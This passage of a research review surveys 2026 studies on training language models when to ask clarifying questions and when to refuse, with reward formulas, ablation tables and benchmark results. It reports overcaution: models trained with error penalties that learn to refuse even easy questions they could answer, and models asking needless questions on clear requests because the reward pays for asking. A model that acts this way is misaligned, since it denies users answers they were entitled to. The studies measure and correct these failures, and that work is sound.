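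Zhao and colleagues also ran a stricter test with two turns, in which the model's first message had to be a question. Gemini answered immediately in 387 of the 400 conversations with false claims, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 1%. Like the training reward, this test rules out early answers, so the trained models' advantage on it is weak evidence that their questions help users.

### CIGAsk: separate rewards for ambiguous and clear questions

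In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) describe CIGAsk, a method that trains a model on questions labeled ambiguous or clear and rewards it differently in the two cases. They report that prompting alone leaves models either asking on every query or asking vague questions. However, the model that always asked was using a template that forces a question, so that result is weaker evidence than it seems. With a prompt that left the choice open, the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model asked for clarification on about 33% of ambiguous questions and 41% of clear ones, so it asked fairly often but failed to pick out the questions that needed it.

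CIGAsk's reward has three parts. The first is the overlap between the final answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1. The second rewards each question for the reply it gets. A frozen copy of the starting model estimates how likely the correct answer is with and without the user's reply, and the question earns more if the reply makes that answer likelier. The third part, which arrives at the end of the conversation, depends only on whether the model asked at all:

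| | Asked | Did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

Li and colleagues call this term asymmetric because a model gains 0.3 for rightly asking but nothing for rightly not asking. This affects the decision when the model can't tell whether a question is ambiguous. Let a be the chance that it is. Asking earns 0.3a − 0.3(1 − a) on average, and not asking earns −0.3a. Considering this term alone, asking is better when a is above one-third. If rightly not asking also earned 0.3, the threshold would be one-half. The asymmetry therefore makes asking the better choice when a is between one-third and one-half.

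The term also deducts 0.3 when the model correctly answers an ambiguous question without asking first. This resembles AskBench's penalty for early answers, but the deduction is smaller than the 1 point for a correct answer, and on clear questions the term favors answering without asking.

Li and colleagues tested the parts separately on PACIFIC, the financial questions that Berant and colleagues also used:

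| Reward | Answer score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 79.5 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without the asymmetric term | 73.6 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Without the reward for useful replies | 74.4 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Without either | 68.3 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The asymmetric term raised the ask rate fivefold on ambiguous questions and sevenfold on clear ones, and the answers improved. Li and colleagues emphasize the gap between the two rates, which grew from 13.5 to 61.3 percentage points. But only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test set has the same mix, about three in five of the full model's clarifying questions went to users who had already been clear, compared with just over half without the term.

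The payoffs alone don't explain Qwen's needless questions, because the same reward had a very different effect on other models. When Li and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B with it, the model asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of clear ones. For Zephyr-7B, the figures were 71.2% and 4.4%. A penalty of 0.3 for needless questions can evidently be enough, but it's unclear why it was less effective with Qwen. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be due to chance. Changing the size of the penalty also had no consistent effect on Qwen, which asked for clarification on 17.5%, 26.0% and 18.8% of clear questions at penalties of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

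The trained Qwen also asked for clarification less often outside its training data. On two sets of general trivia questions, it did so in 5.6% and 9.4% of cases, and some of those requests were reasonable. For example, when one user wanted to know who had won the Oscar for best director "this month", the model asked which year.

### GRIL: a reward for noticing a gap early

CIGAsk gives a question the same reward whenever it comes, but GRIL, a method introduced in *Pause or Fabricate?* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), reduces the reward with each turn of delay. GRIL trains models on math problems, half of which lack a sentence containing a necessary number. A model "asks" by answering "insufficient information", and the software then supplies the missing sentence. Because the model doesn't have to work out what to ask for, this answer is partly a question and partly a refusal.

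If each success counts as 1, an incomplete problem earns

R = 0.3 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.7 × solved,

where n is the number of turns before the model reports the gap. A report on the first turn adds 0.30, one on the second 0.15 and one on the third 0.075. An attempt to solve the incomplete problem earns nothing and gets the reply that the answer is wrong. On a complete problem, a correct answer earns 1 and an unnecessary report loses 2.

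The decay favors early reports, but the penalty of 2 matters far more when the model is unsure whether anything is missing. Suppose that the model could first try to solve the problem and report a gap on the next turn if told that it was wrong. Waiting would lose it only 0.15 on an incomplete problem, whereas a false alarm loses 2. If h is the chance that the problem is incomplete, an immediate report is better when

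0.15 × h > 2 × (1 − h),

which requires h to be above 93%. For a model that would keep guessing after the error message, the threshold is about 67%, assuming that it can solve the problem once it has the missing number. Either threshold is well above the one-third in CIGAsk.

The trained models raised few false alarms. On a test that mixed complete and incomplete problems equally, Qiu and colleagues measured how many gaps the models found and how many of their reports were correct. From these figures one can work out how often they reported a gap in a complete problem:

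| Model | Gaps found | Reports that were correct | Complete problems wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 41.9% | 95.1% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained | 86.1% | 96.1% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 75.6% | 96.8% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 88.6% | 98.1% | 1.7% |

The smaller model found twice as many gaps and wrongly flagged roughly one more complete problem in a hundred as incomplete. This is a much better tradeoff than CollabLLM's, and GRIL's training data and penalty are the obvious reasons. It helps that missing numbers in school math are easier to identify than missing preferences in a request for a blog post.

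The models also became better at complete problems. On GSM8K, a standard set of such problems, the smaller model's success rate rose from 52.0% to 69.7% and the larger one's from 77.1% to 83.7%. Qiu and colleagues suspect that checking for gaps makes a model reason more carefully. A simpler explanation is that half of the training rewarded the models for solving complete problems. Training a model only on complete problems would help distinguish between these explanations.

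With the decay, which rewards early reporting, a model found 93.6% of the gaps and solved 61.7% of the problems. Without it, the model found 89.4% of the gaps and solved 65.9% of the problems, and its responses were almost twice as long. Qiu and colleagues think the decay may lead the model to give up too soon on hard problems. The differences are small, but they are what one would expect from a reward that gives no credit for time spent checking that a number is really missing.

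### When a model learns to refuse everything

GRIL's model gets the missing sentence after it reports a gap. If declining to answer ends the conversation instead, training with penalties for errors can go wrong more dramatically. Che and colleagues study rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −L for a mistake. Researchers increasingly recommend such rewards to reduce hallucination, where a model confidently makes things up, because they remove the incentive to guess.

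Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, a model gets 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones right, and L = 4.5. Chow's threshold is then 82%, so the model should answer the easy questions and refuse the hard ones. On average, answering an easy question earns 0.45 and answering a hard one earns −3.4. Each update therefore pushes the model away from answering hard questions much more strongly than towards answering easy ones. If a shared tendency to answer controls both decisions, the model becomes less likely to answer easy questions too.

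Answering easy questions still earns points, but this does little to bring the chance of answering back up once it is very low. The size of the push toward answering is multiplied by the chance of answering times the chance of refusing. This product is 0.25 at even odds, about 0.01 when the model answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers one time in ten thousand. A model that almost never answers is almost never rewarded for a right answer. Training usually includes a penalty for straying from the original model as a safeguard. Che and colleagues show that the pull of this penalty is multiplied by the same product, so the safeguard also becomes weak when the model rarely answers.

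The theorem applies when answering everything loses points on average, the decision for every question depends on a shared signal with a limited range, and the model can choose to refuse during training. Under these and some technical conditions, the average loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the training time. The score climbs towards zero, which might look like progress even though the model is giving up on questions it could answer. If each question has its own independent setting for whether to answer, this doesn't happen, and the model ends up close to Chow's rule.

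GRPO can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size. If only one of eight attempts contains an answer, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives that attempt a score of about 2.6 if it is right and −2.6 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for a mistake is 1 point or 9. Training then proceeds as if L were 1, and the threshold for answering falls from 82% to 50% in the example. So once the model rarely answers, GRPO trains it to answer questions on which the designer wanted it to stay silent.

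The experiments trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia questions, with easy and hard ones mixed so that answering everything would lose points. The model had to start with one of two tokens, which committed it to answering or refusing. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, its median probability of answering fell from nearly 1 to below 0.01 within ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time, so it hadn't lost the knowledge. When they repeated the training without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1. This is strong evidence that the penalties on hard questions caused the refusals on easy ones.

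One run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and stayed collapsed for about 6,000. By the end of the run, the model was again answering most of the easy questions. The theory allows for such a late recovery, but few developers would keep training a collapsed model for that long.

Che and colleagues' repair is to take refusal out of training. The model answers every question and also reports its confidence that the answer is right. Its reward is

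R = 2 × correct + 1 − (correct − confidence)²,

where correct is 1 or 0. The squared term is lowest on average when the reported confidence matches the true chance of being right. After training, the developer chooses a threshold and hides the answers below it. Because the model always gives an answer and a confidence, it always gets feedback on both. The reward for correctness is necessary too. Without it, a model that is right on less than half of the hard questions could score better by answering them worse and honestly reporting low confidence.

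With this reward, the smaller model answered about 80% of the questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. Its confidence was still too low on many easy questions. The researchers attribute this to the simple component that reads the confidence from the model's internal state.

But collapse is avoidable. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with penalties equivalent to L = 1.5, 3 and 9, and let it write "IDK" instead of an answer. Before training, it answered 79.4% of the trivia questions in their main test, and 57% of those answers were right. Answering everything would therefore have lost points on average, as it did in Che and colleagues' experiments. After 252 updates, the four versions still answered between 27.5% and 46.3% of the questions. But the best of them scored barely higher than a model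 that never answers, and the differences between versions could be due to chance.

A separate answer checker worked better, which fits Che and colleagues' advice to keep the decision to refuse out of the model's training. Terven and colleagues trained a copy of the model to judge whether the original's answers were right. Compared with a filter based on the original model's own confidence, the checker showed more answers (30.9% vs. 20.2%), and a smaller share of them were wrong (14.5% vs. 23.0%). On a second set of questions, it still beat the filter but did worse than showing no answers.

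### From refusals to questions

Some of this also applies to clarifying questions. Suppose that half of all requests are completely clear and that the model's best reading of the other half is right 60% of the time. With c = 0.05 and no penalty for errors, asking gains 0.35 on an unclear request and loses 0.05 on a clear one. An error penalty of L = 3 raises the gain to 1.55 but leaves the loss at 0.05, so the overall incentive to ask is stronger. If the same tendency to ask affects how the model handles both kinds of request, it may start asking about clear ones too. Once it asks nearly every time, it rarely tries answering directly, so it rarely learns that the question was unnecessary.

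GRPO could counteract this by magnifying the small loss on clear requests, as in the earlier example with c = 0.05, but only while some attempts in the group are direct answers.

The main difference between refusing and asking is that a refusal ends the conversation with a score of 0, while a question usually leads to a reply and then an answer, which is scored. A model that always asks still practices answering and still gives users what they wanted after an extra step, so it would do less harm than a model that always refuses. The exception is a hedging question that ends the conversation. It gets the same score as a refusal, so the same collapse should be possible.

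A model could always state its best answer and its confidence, and software could ask a question when the confidence is low. The model would have to report separately how sure it is of what the user means and how sure it is of the answer, because a single number can't distinguish the two kinds of doubt. In the solvent example, a single confidence would be 50%, and the software would ask the user something only a chemist could settle.

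All of this is inferred from payoffs, and there is less evidence that trained models hedge. AskBench and CIGAsk show that models ask needless questions after training with rewards that favor asking. A needless question is a hedge only if the model asks it because of the penalty for a wrong answer, and neither experiment varied that penalty. CIGAsk doesn't have one, since a wrong answer just gets no credit for overlap. The 0.3 points it gives for asking when a question might be ambiguous better explain its needless questions. AskBench does penalize wrong answers, but its larger penalty for early answers would produce the same questions even without the penalty for wrong ones.

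Che and colleagues did isolate the effect of penalties, but on refusals rather than clarifying questions. Terven and colleagues' results suggest that even refusal rates can change little when the stated penalty for a mistake rises. When they raised the confidence required for answering from 65% to 85%, which triples the penalty for an error relative to the reward for a right answer, the share of questions the model answered fell by only about 2 percentage points. It fell about as much in a version of the model whose training reward had ignored the stated requirement.

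A direct test for hedging would be to train the same model with several values of the penalty L and then give it clear questions about facts it doesn't know. The user can't help with these, so if the model asked for clarification more often as L rose, the penalty would be the likely reason.

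## A task where the right number of questions is known

Training on whole conversations can also make a model ask too few questions. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses a shopping task in which an oracle, a program that does the task almost perfectly, shows how many questions each request needs, so both needless questions and premature answers can be counted. The researchers first trained a model to imitate the oracle. Two common reinforcement learning methods then made it worse, mainly because it began to stop one question short. This result is the main counterexample to the idea that training on whole conversations leads to over-asking.

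### The task and its oracle

The episodes come from SIMMC 2.1, a public collection of shopping dialogues. In one, a customer looking at tops asks "How highly rated is that one?" and could mean any of seven items. The model sees the conversation and a numbered list of those items, with each one's brand, price, rating, sizes and position in the store, but not its color. On each turn, the model either names an item, which ends the episode, or asks about one attribute, such as the brand. A scripted user always answers truthfully.

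A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and each question costs 0.1. The model may ask three questions. If it insists on asking more, the episode ends with a random choice among the remaining items, which is milder than AskBench's penalty for still asking on the last turn. The average reward is therefore

R = 2 × accuracy − 1 − 0.1 × questions per episode.

A question is worth asking if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 5 percentage points, the same threshold as in the first worked example. When two items remain, guessing scores 0 on average and asking a question that identifies the right one scores 0.9, so the model should nearly always ask it.

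The oracle repeatedly asks about the attribute that best divides the remaining items, until only one is left. Of the 2,483 test episodes, 1,701 need no question, 550 need one, 184 need two and 48 need three or more, including 12 that no set of questions can resolve. An answer is on time if it comes after exactly as many questions as the oracle asks.

The test is a weak measure of over-asking on clear requests, because a clear request comes with only one item on the list and a trained model can immediately detect that no question is needed. It is harder for a model to stop at the right point once it has started asking.

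### Questions that clarify nothing

Khebour and Krishnaswamy began with an untrained Qwen2.5-7B, telling it only that it was a shopping assistant and should respond to the customer. They compared it with the same model under stricter instructions:

| Instruction | Accuracy | Questions per episode | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to the customer | 0.782 | 0.79 | 0.486 |
| Answer immediately | 0.792 | 0 | 0.584 |
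| Ask once, then answer | 0.892 | 1.00 | 0.684 |

When the model chose whether to ask, it was slightly less accurate than when it never asked, and penalties for questions accounted for 0.079 of the 0.098 gap in reward. It appeared to ask on 52% of the clear episodes but only 26% of the ambiguous ones. On these figures, the model seems to over-ask and fails to identify when a question is needed.

But the software counted any reply that ended with a question mark or began with a question word. In a smaller development set, it counted 368 of the model's first replies as questions. At least 234 of these were offers or follow-ups, such as "Is there anything else you need help with?", and only six asked which item the customer meant. In another reply, the model guessed which pair of jeans the customer meant, gave the price, and offered to add the jeans to the cart. The software recorded this as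 a question about price.

The model's main fault was therefore answering too early, but counting question marks made the fault look like over-asking. An offer at the end of a reply may be tiresome, but the customer already has an answer and can ignore the offer. A clarifying question delays the answer until the customer replies.

The last row of the table shows that the untrained model could ask useful questions when told to. Asking one question in every episode raised its accuracy by 10 points over answering immediately, even though two-thirds of the episodes needed no question.

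### Stopping one question short

Khebour and Krishnaswamy then trained the model on the oracle's decisions. This supervised training taught it to ask in every ambiguous episode and in none of the clear ones. Starting from that model, they tried three kinds of reinforcement learning, with five runs of each:

- GRPO works as in the earlier studies, here with four attempts at each episode.
- ArCHer trains a critic, a component that estimates the reward each possible question or answer will lead to, and uses it both to choose between them and to train the model that writes them.
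- BACE, their own method, leaves the supervised model unchanged and trains only a small chooser, which decides whether to use the question or the answer that the model has written.

The table shows the share of answers that came on time, according to how many questions the oracle needed.

| Training | Reward | One question | Two questions | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.938 | 97.8% | 89.1% | 66.7% |
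| GRPO | 0.926 | 99.2% | 70.2% | 35.0% |
| ArCHer | 0.918 | 98.5% | 64.7% | 34.2% |
| BACE | 0.940 | 97.8% | 85.3% | 83.3% |

After training with GRPO or ArCHer, the model still handled one-question episodes well but often failed when it needed to ask more than one question. The ArCHer-trained model usually failed by answering one question too early. The average reward hardly reflects these failures because only 9% of the test episodes need more than one question.

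In one episode, the customer asks about a gray jacket and there are eight candidates, five of them the same model. The supervised model and BACE first ask about the brand, which leaves five jackets. They then ask whether the jacket is on the left or right side of the store, which leaves two, and whether it is in the top or bottom half, which leaves the correct one. GRPO and ArCHer stop after the second question and pick the wrong jacket. Stopping there was a mistake even under the reward, because a third question would have reduced the reward by only 0.1 and raised the chance of success from 50% to 100%.

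GRPO's lower reward comes mostly from one of its five runs. After about 8,000 training episodes, that run stopped asking second questions. By the end, it was answering after a single question in 84% of the episodes that needed two or more, and its reward was 0.881. The other four runs averaged about 0.937, almost the same as the supervised model. But on episodes that needed three or more questions, the spread of the results implies that none of the five runs matched the supervised model's 66.7%.

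On the development set, one of the five GRPO runs asks no questions in any ambiguous episode, but on the test set all five ask in every one. The two sets are built in the same way, so the difference is hard to explain. The run asks too few questions on both sets, but its exact on-time rates may be unreliable.

### The rule that BACE learned

BACE was the only one of the three methods that didn't make the supervised model worse. Over 99% of its decisions followed the rule of asking while more than one item is still possible. Its five runs agreed on the number of questions and the answer in nearly every test episode.

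The rule would be easy to write by hand, because software keeps a list of the items that fit the replies so far and gives the chooser the length of that list. BACE's reward is only 0.002 above the supervised model's. But BACE learned the rule from the same rewards and episodes that GRPO and ArCHer used, so those rewards are compatible with stopping at the right time.

Shorter BACE runs sometimes stopped following the rule, and their errors at the end of training were again mostly missing questions. One run ended up asking no question in 22% of the ambiguous development episodes, and a repeat with the same random seed asked none in 53%. Another run asked in nearly every clear episode after one round of training, but the next round corrected this.

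BACE also shows that the oracle's number of questions is right only for a player whose questions are as good as the oracle's. When Khebour and Krishnaswamy gave the chooser a weaker question-writer, trained without extra synthetic episodes, the chooser answered later than the oracle more often. Its on-time rate was 95.4%, below the main version's 98.1%, but its reward was the highest, at 0.945. Its questions narrowed the list less, so it needed more of them, and the extra questions were worth asking.

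### Possible causes of early answers

The 0.1 penalty for each question may discourage the model from asking, because the penalty is certain and the model gains only if the reply helps. On average, the gain is far larger than the penalty, but GRPO can obscure much of the difference. Suppose that two items remain after two questions, and that two of the four attempts guess while the other two ask again. Asking earns 0.7, a correct guess 0.8 and a wrong one −1.2.

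- One time in four, both guesses are lucky, and guessing scores 0.1 higher than asking.
- One time in four, both guesses are wrong, and asking scores 1.9 higher.
- Otherwise one guess is right and one is wrong, and asking is better on average.

Because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's scores, the 0.1 advantage for guessing affects an update as much as the 1.9 advantage for asking. The mixed groups still favour asking overall, but a few lucky guesses could push a run towards guessing. Once all four attempts stop early, GRPO has no example of the reward for asking another question, so the run may not recover. Chance matters more when there are few updates, and GRPO made only 38 to 66 in each run, probably because the four attempts usually scored the same.

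Another possible cause is sparse reward, meaning that the model learns only from the final result. Zhang and colleagues also note that such a score doesn't separate good questions from bad ones. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) argues that when a user reveals a task bit by bit, rewarding only full solutions encourages the model to attempt one on every turn, before it has the details it needs. This incentive is weaker in the shopping task, where a wrong attempt loses a point and ends the episode. ArCHer still answered early even though its critic estimates the value of each turn separately, which also suggests that sparse reward isn't the whole explanation.

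The explanation that Khebour and Krishnaswamy do test is that episodes needing several questions are rare. Only 9% of the real training episodes need two or more questions, and under 2% need three or more. They therefore created 18,600 synthetic episodes, mostly needing two or three questions, by removing some of the candidates from real ones. They then compared supervised training on three sets of episodes:

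| Training episodes | Accuracy when two or more questions are needed |
|---|---|
| 150 real | 33% |
| 11,035 real | 71% |
| The same, plus 18,600 synthetic | 88% |

Even the model trained on 150 episodes was fairly good at deciding whether to ask a first question. Learning how to continue took many more examples, so rarity matters in supervised training.

The reinforcement learning runs then used only the real episodes, in which long exchanges are rare. This may be why the models trained with GRPO and ArCHer lost some of what they had learned from the synthetic episodes, but Khebour and Krishnaswamy didn't test this by adding those episodes to the reinforcement learning. They also didn't vary the penalty for asking a question. The model trained with BACE avoided early answers with the same penalty and the same real episodes. But before its reinforcement learning began, the researchers had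 measured the results of both asking and answering at each decision, and made sure that half of these decisions had more than one item left.

Some of the tendency may exist before any such training. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), models were more likely to stop asking questions too early when more details were missing. They did better when the test software rejected any answer given before the third question. The paper suggests that the rejection itself may have helped by signaling that the model needed more information.

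### Paying for information

Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, tested the sparse-reward explanation more directly. They trained a small medical model, MedGemma-4B, on simulated cases where it can ask about symptoms and test results before choosing an action. Each question carries a penalty of 0.03, and an exact oracle computes when further questions stop being worthwhile.

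When Murphy and Saenz rewarded only the final decision, minus a penalty for asking questions, GRPO again led to fewer questions. In cases of chest or abdominal pain, the average number of questions fell from 2.5 to 1.8, although the oracle asks 3.9. In requests to refill a prescription, it fell from 2.8 after supervised training to 1.3 after GRPO. The average reward rose in both tasks, but the refill model's average score on high-risk patients fell from 0.195 to 0.032. This drop is concerning, but only seven of the test patients were high-risk, too few to measure its size reliably.

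They then added a reward for each question, proportional to how much the reply reduced uncertainty about the patient. They tried several sizes of this reward on a task about anticoagulant doses, where the oracle asks about 2.8 questions. The last column shows the score with the penalties for questions added back, to show how good the decisions were.

| Weight on information | Questions | Score | Score before question charges |
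|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 2.76 | −0.022 | 0.061 |
| 0 | 1.40 | −0.012 | 0.030 |
| 0.03 | 1.24 | −0.010 | 0.027 |
| 0.1 | 2.67 | −0.036 | 0.044 |
| 0.2 | 4.10 | −0.091 | 0.032 |

Increasing the reward for information made a model that had asked too few questions ask too many. The break-even rule explains where this happens. A useful reply reduces uncertainty by about 0.33 on Murphy and Saenz's scale, so at a weight of 0.1 it earns a reward of 0.033, just above the 0.03 penalty for asking. At a weight of 0.2 it earns 0.066, so asking increases the total reward even if the reply doesn't change the treatment.

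The model that asked 4.1 questions made decisions about as good as the one that asked 1.4, so the extra questions were over-asking. The model trained with a weight of 0.1 asked almost exactly as many questions as the oracle but scored below the untrained model. Unlike the oracle, a small model may not make perfect use of every reply. Each row comes from a single run on 60 cases, so the changes in the number of questions are more reliable than the small differences in score.

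In the chest and abdominal pain cases, a weight of 0.2 worked better. Over three runs, the average score was 0.313, compared with 0.285 for training on the outcome alone, but the model still asked only 2.1 questions. Sparse reward therefore seems to be part of the reason for early answers. The right correction depends on the task, and too much of it makes the model over-ask again.

### What to ask and when to stop

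*Asking for What Was Never Requested* (Levy, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) measures the choice of questions and the decision to stop separately. Its method, Q&D (questioner and drafter), trains one model to ask questions while a second, fixed model updates a draft answer. The questions go to a search tool instead of a user, so a needless question wastes time but takes no effort from a person. The tasks require several facts, often in sequence, and the benchmarks list the paragraphs that contain them, so software can check at every step whether the questioner has all the evidence.

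The training uses two kinds of comparison. Question pairs teach the model to prefer questions that lead to more of the evidence. Stop pairs teach it to prefer asking over stopping while evidence is missing. These results are from 132 development tasks in MuSiQue, the benchmark with the longest chains of facts. The gain is how many percentage points more of the evidence the trained model finds than the untrained model when both ask a similar number of questions.

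| Training | Gain in evidence | Stops when finished | Asks when unfinished | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.3% | 96.4% | 6.3 |
| Imitation of good decisions | 4.9 | 95.1% | 86.8% | 3.1 |
| Question pairs | 16.7 | 98.7% | 86.0% | 2.5 |
| Stop pairs only | −0.5 | 10.1% | 99.6% | 7.0 |
| Both kinds of pairs, first run | 15.7 | 42.7% | 94.2% | 4.2 |

The untrained model rarely stopped when it had all the evidence. Training on question pairs fixed this, but the model then also stopped at 14% of the points where evidence was still missing. Training on both kinds of pairs kept most of the gain in evidence and made early stops rarer, but the model stopped at only 43% of the points where it had all the evidence, short of the 85% target Levy and colleagues had set. They conclude that models learn what to ask more readily than when to stop.

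The training data may explain part of this. The final stage left out 4,876 pairs from points where the evidence was complete, so all of its stop pairs favored asking. It isn't surprising that the model became slower to stop. Training on the omitted pairs as well would show whether stopping is harder to learn.

On new MuSiQue tasks, the final model still asked fewer questions than the untrained one, 4.2 instead of 5.9, and found 91% of the evidence instead of 82%. So in this case, training a model on the results of its questions reduced over-asking.

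On StrategyQA, a benchmark whose questions don't spell out the steps needed to answer them, the trained model had the opposite problem. It asked half as many questions as the untrained model and continued 7 percentage points less often when evidence was missing. Among attempts that ended without the evidence needed for the answer, the model had chosen to stop in 92% after one training run and 86% after the other, compared with 39% for the untrained model. Levy and colleagues tried to correct this by training a model to stop only once it had the needed evidence, but the new model found that evidence 7.5 percentage points less often than a comparable model without the correction.

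## Measuring questions that were not needed

In the shopping task, a program can compute how many questions each request needs. Nobody can do that for a request about a payroll spreadsheet or a bug report, so researchers usually take a complete request, remove some information and see whether the model's questions improve the result. These tests show that some general assistants also over-ask when their instructions invite questions. Without such instructions, most rarely ask, even when a request is ambiguous.

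### What a test has to contain

A test made only of unclear requests can't detect needless questions about clear ones. Suppose that a test has 100 unclear requests and that its designers then add the complete version of each:

| Model | Asks on unclear | Asks on clear | Right choices, unclear only | Right choices, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 100 | 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Asks selectively | 85 | 10 | 85 of 100 | 175 of 200 |
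| Never asks | 0 | 0 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

The model that always asks gets a perfect score on the unclear requests alone, beating the selective model. When the clear versions are also scored, it does no better than a model that never asks. CollabLLM's test revealed the model's needless clarifying questions only because the test included questions that were already clear.

*CLEAT* (2026) trains agents to clarify. Its agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions in IN3 and made the right decision on 83.95% of all instructions, vague and clear. If asking counts as right for every vague instruction, the agent must have asked unnecessary questions on at least 16% of the clear ones. Other methods in the comparison had similar ask rates but quite different accuracy.

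The designers also need a record of what they removed, so that they can tell which questions were on target. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave their judge both versions of each bug report for this reason. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) uses its record of missing facts, which it calls blockers, to compute a score called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

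Precision is the share of questions that are relevant to a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the questions resolve. The score is their harmonic mean. If an agent asks 50 questions and only three are relevant, but those three resolve all three of the task's blockers, its recall is 1, its precision is 0.06, and its score is 0.11. The score doesn't penalize an agent for asking a relevant question five times in different words, because every version counts as relevant. It also can't be calculated for a complete request, because there are no blockers and recall is undefined.

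Finally, the test needs the result that the model would have reached without the question. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, wrote 48 computer tasks in one complete and six unclear versions, and ran five models on all of them. Each model worked in four harnesses, the software that supplies a model with context and tools. Nobody answered the agents' questions. Instead, the researchers estimated what the answers could have been worth:

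gain = average of C × (F − J),

where C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if not, J is the success of that run, and F is the average success of the same model and harness on the complete version. On the complete version itself, the expected gain is zero, so any question there is pure cost. The estimate is generous to questions about unclear versions, because it assumes that every question brings out all the missing information, however badly the agent phrased it.

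Even so, the estimated gains came mostly from work that the agents had left unfinished. When the task left a restriction vague or unstated, such as which files the agent could open, compliance fell by 73 percentage points, while task completion fell by only 2. The agents' questions would have prevented few of these violations.

The requests that a test treats as clear also need checking, because some may be underspecified, and a model may be right to ask about those. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) ran a classifier over several widely used question sets and found that the share of underspecified questions ranged from 16% to more than half.

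### Removing details from long tasks

*LHAW*, from Scale AI, contains 285 altered versions of office tasks, bug fixes and tasks that require several software tools. In one of the original tasks, the agent has to calculate each employee's earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates. The altered version names the files and the spreadsheet to produce but leaves out the calculation.

To choose what to remove, a language model splits each task into pieces of information. It rates each piece as 0, 0.5 or 1 on two scales: how badly a wrong value would damage the result (criticality) and how easily the agent could work out the right one (guessability). The priority for removal is

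criticality × (1 − guessability).

The required name of an output file scores 1, because the agent can't guess it and the wrong name fails the task. An equally critical input file scores 0.5, because the agent might find it by listing the folder. The pipeline deletes one or two pieces of information from a task, and agents then attempt the altered task several times without help. A task is outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if results vary, and benign if every attempt succeeds. The pipeline discards altered tasks that are valid new tasks, because they leave the agent nothing to ask about. For example, deleting the age range from a request for users aged 18 to 34 leaves a request for all users.

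In the main test, agents could question a simulated user who had the original task. A judge model checked each run for the kinds of over-asking described earlier. It could flag a run for redundant questions only if the agent asked at least two questions in that run, but one question about something the task already states was enough to flag a run for unnecessary questions. The flag for excessive cost required at least three questions and a cost-efficiency below 0.3, though the judge's instructions don't include a formula for cost-efficiency.

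These results cover the 100 tasks that require software tools. A task counts as a success if at least one of three runs passed. The last two columns are shares of the runs in which the model asked something. The judge's results aren't labeled by type of task, but the number of runs matches these tasks.

| Model | Runs with questions | Success, no questions allowed | Success, questions allowed | Gain per question | Over-asked | Under-asked |
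|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% | 0.07 | 38% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% | 0.17 | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% | 0.15 | 15% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% | 72% | 0.16 | 12% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% | 0.15 | 8% | 31% |

The gain per question is the percentage-point rise in success divided by the number of questions asked in all runs. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet each gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked about 480 questions and Sonnet asked 186. This comparison is better evidence of over-asking than the judge's flags because it depends only on counts and test results.

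The average gain can be large even when the last few questions add little. *LHAW* also gave Sonnet different descriptions of the user, which changed how often Sonnet asked questions. The gain in this experiment is the increase in checkpoints passed, a measure of partial success.

| What the agent is told about the user | Questions | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
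| Nothing (original instructions) | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Waiting to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 points |

Each extra point took about nine more questions between the first and second rows, and about 35 between the second and last. The average gain per question fell only from 0.13 to 0.09, so it greatly overstates how useful the later questions were.

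The flags probably miss some over-asking. Models that asked anything averaged between 1.05 and 1.73 questions per run, so the flag for excessive cost can rarely have applied. The judge found fault with the wording in 97% of GPT-5.2's runs with questions, most often for packing several questions into one. If such a message counts as a single question, GPT-5.2's user had more to answer than the totals show. And if an agent asks for something it could have looked up itself, the judge labels this poor targeting instead of over-asking.

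There is also no run in which an agent gets the complete task and is free to ask questions. The benign tasks come closest, since agents succeed at them without help. On the benign office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 58% of its runs, compared with 74% on the outcome-critical ones. When it had to write a plan first, it asked in 88% of the benign runs and 77% of the critical ones. Asking more often where the answer matters less is a bad sign, although there are only 15 benign office tasks and an agent can't know in advance that its guess will work. The agents' instructions encouraged questions, with a warning that the task "may be missing critical information" and a direction to ask for any missing details.

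### Regret

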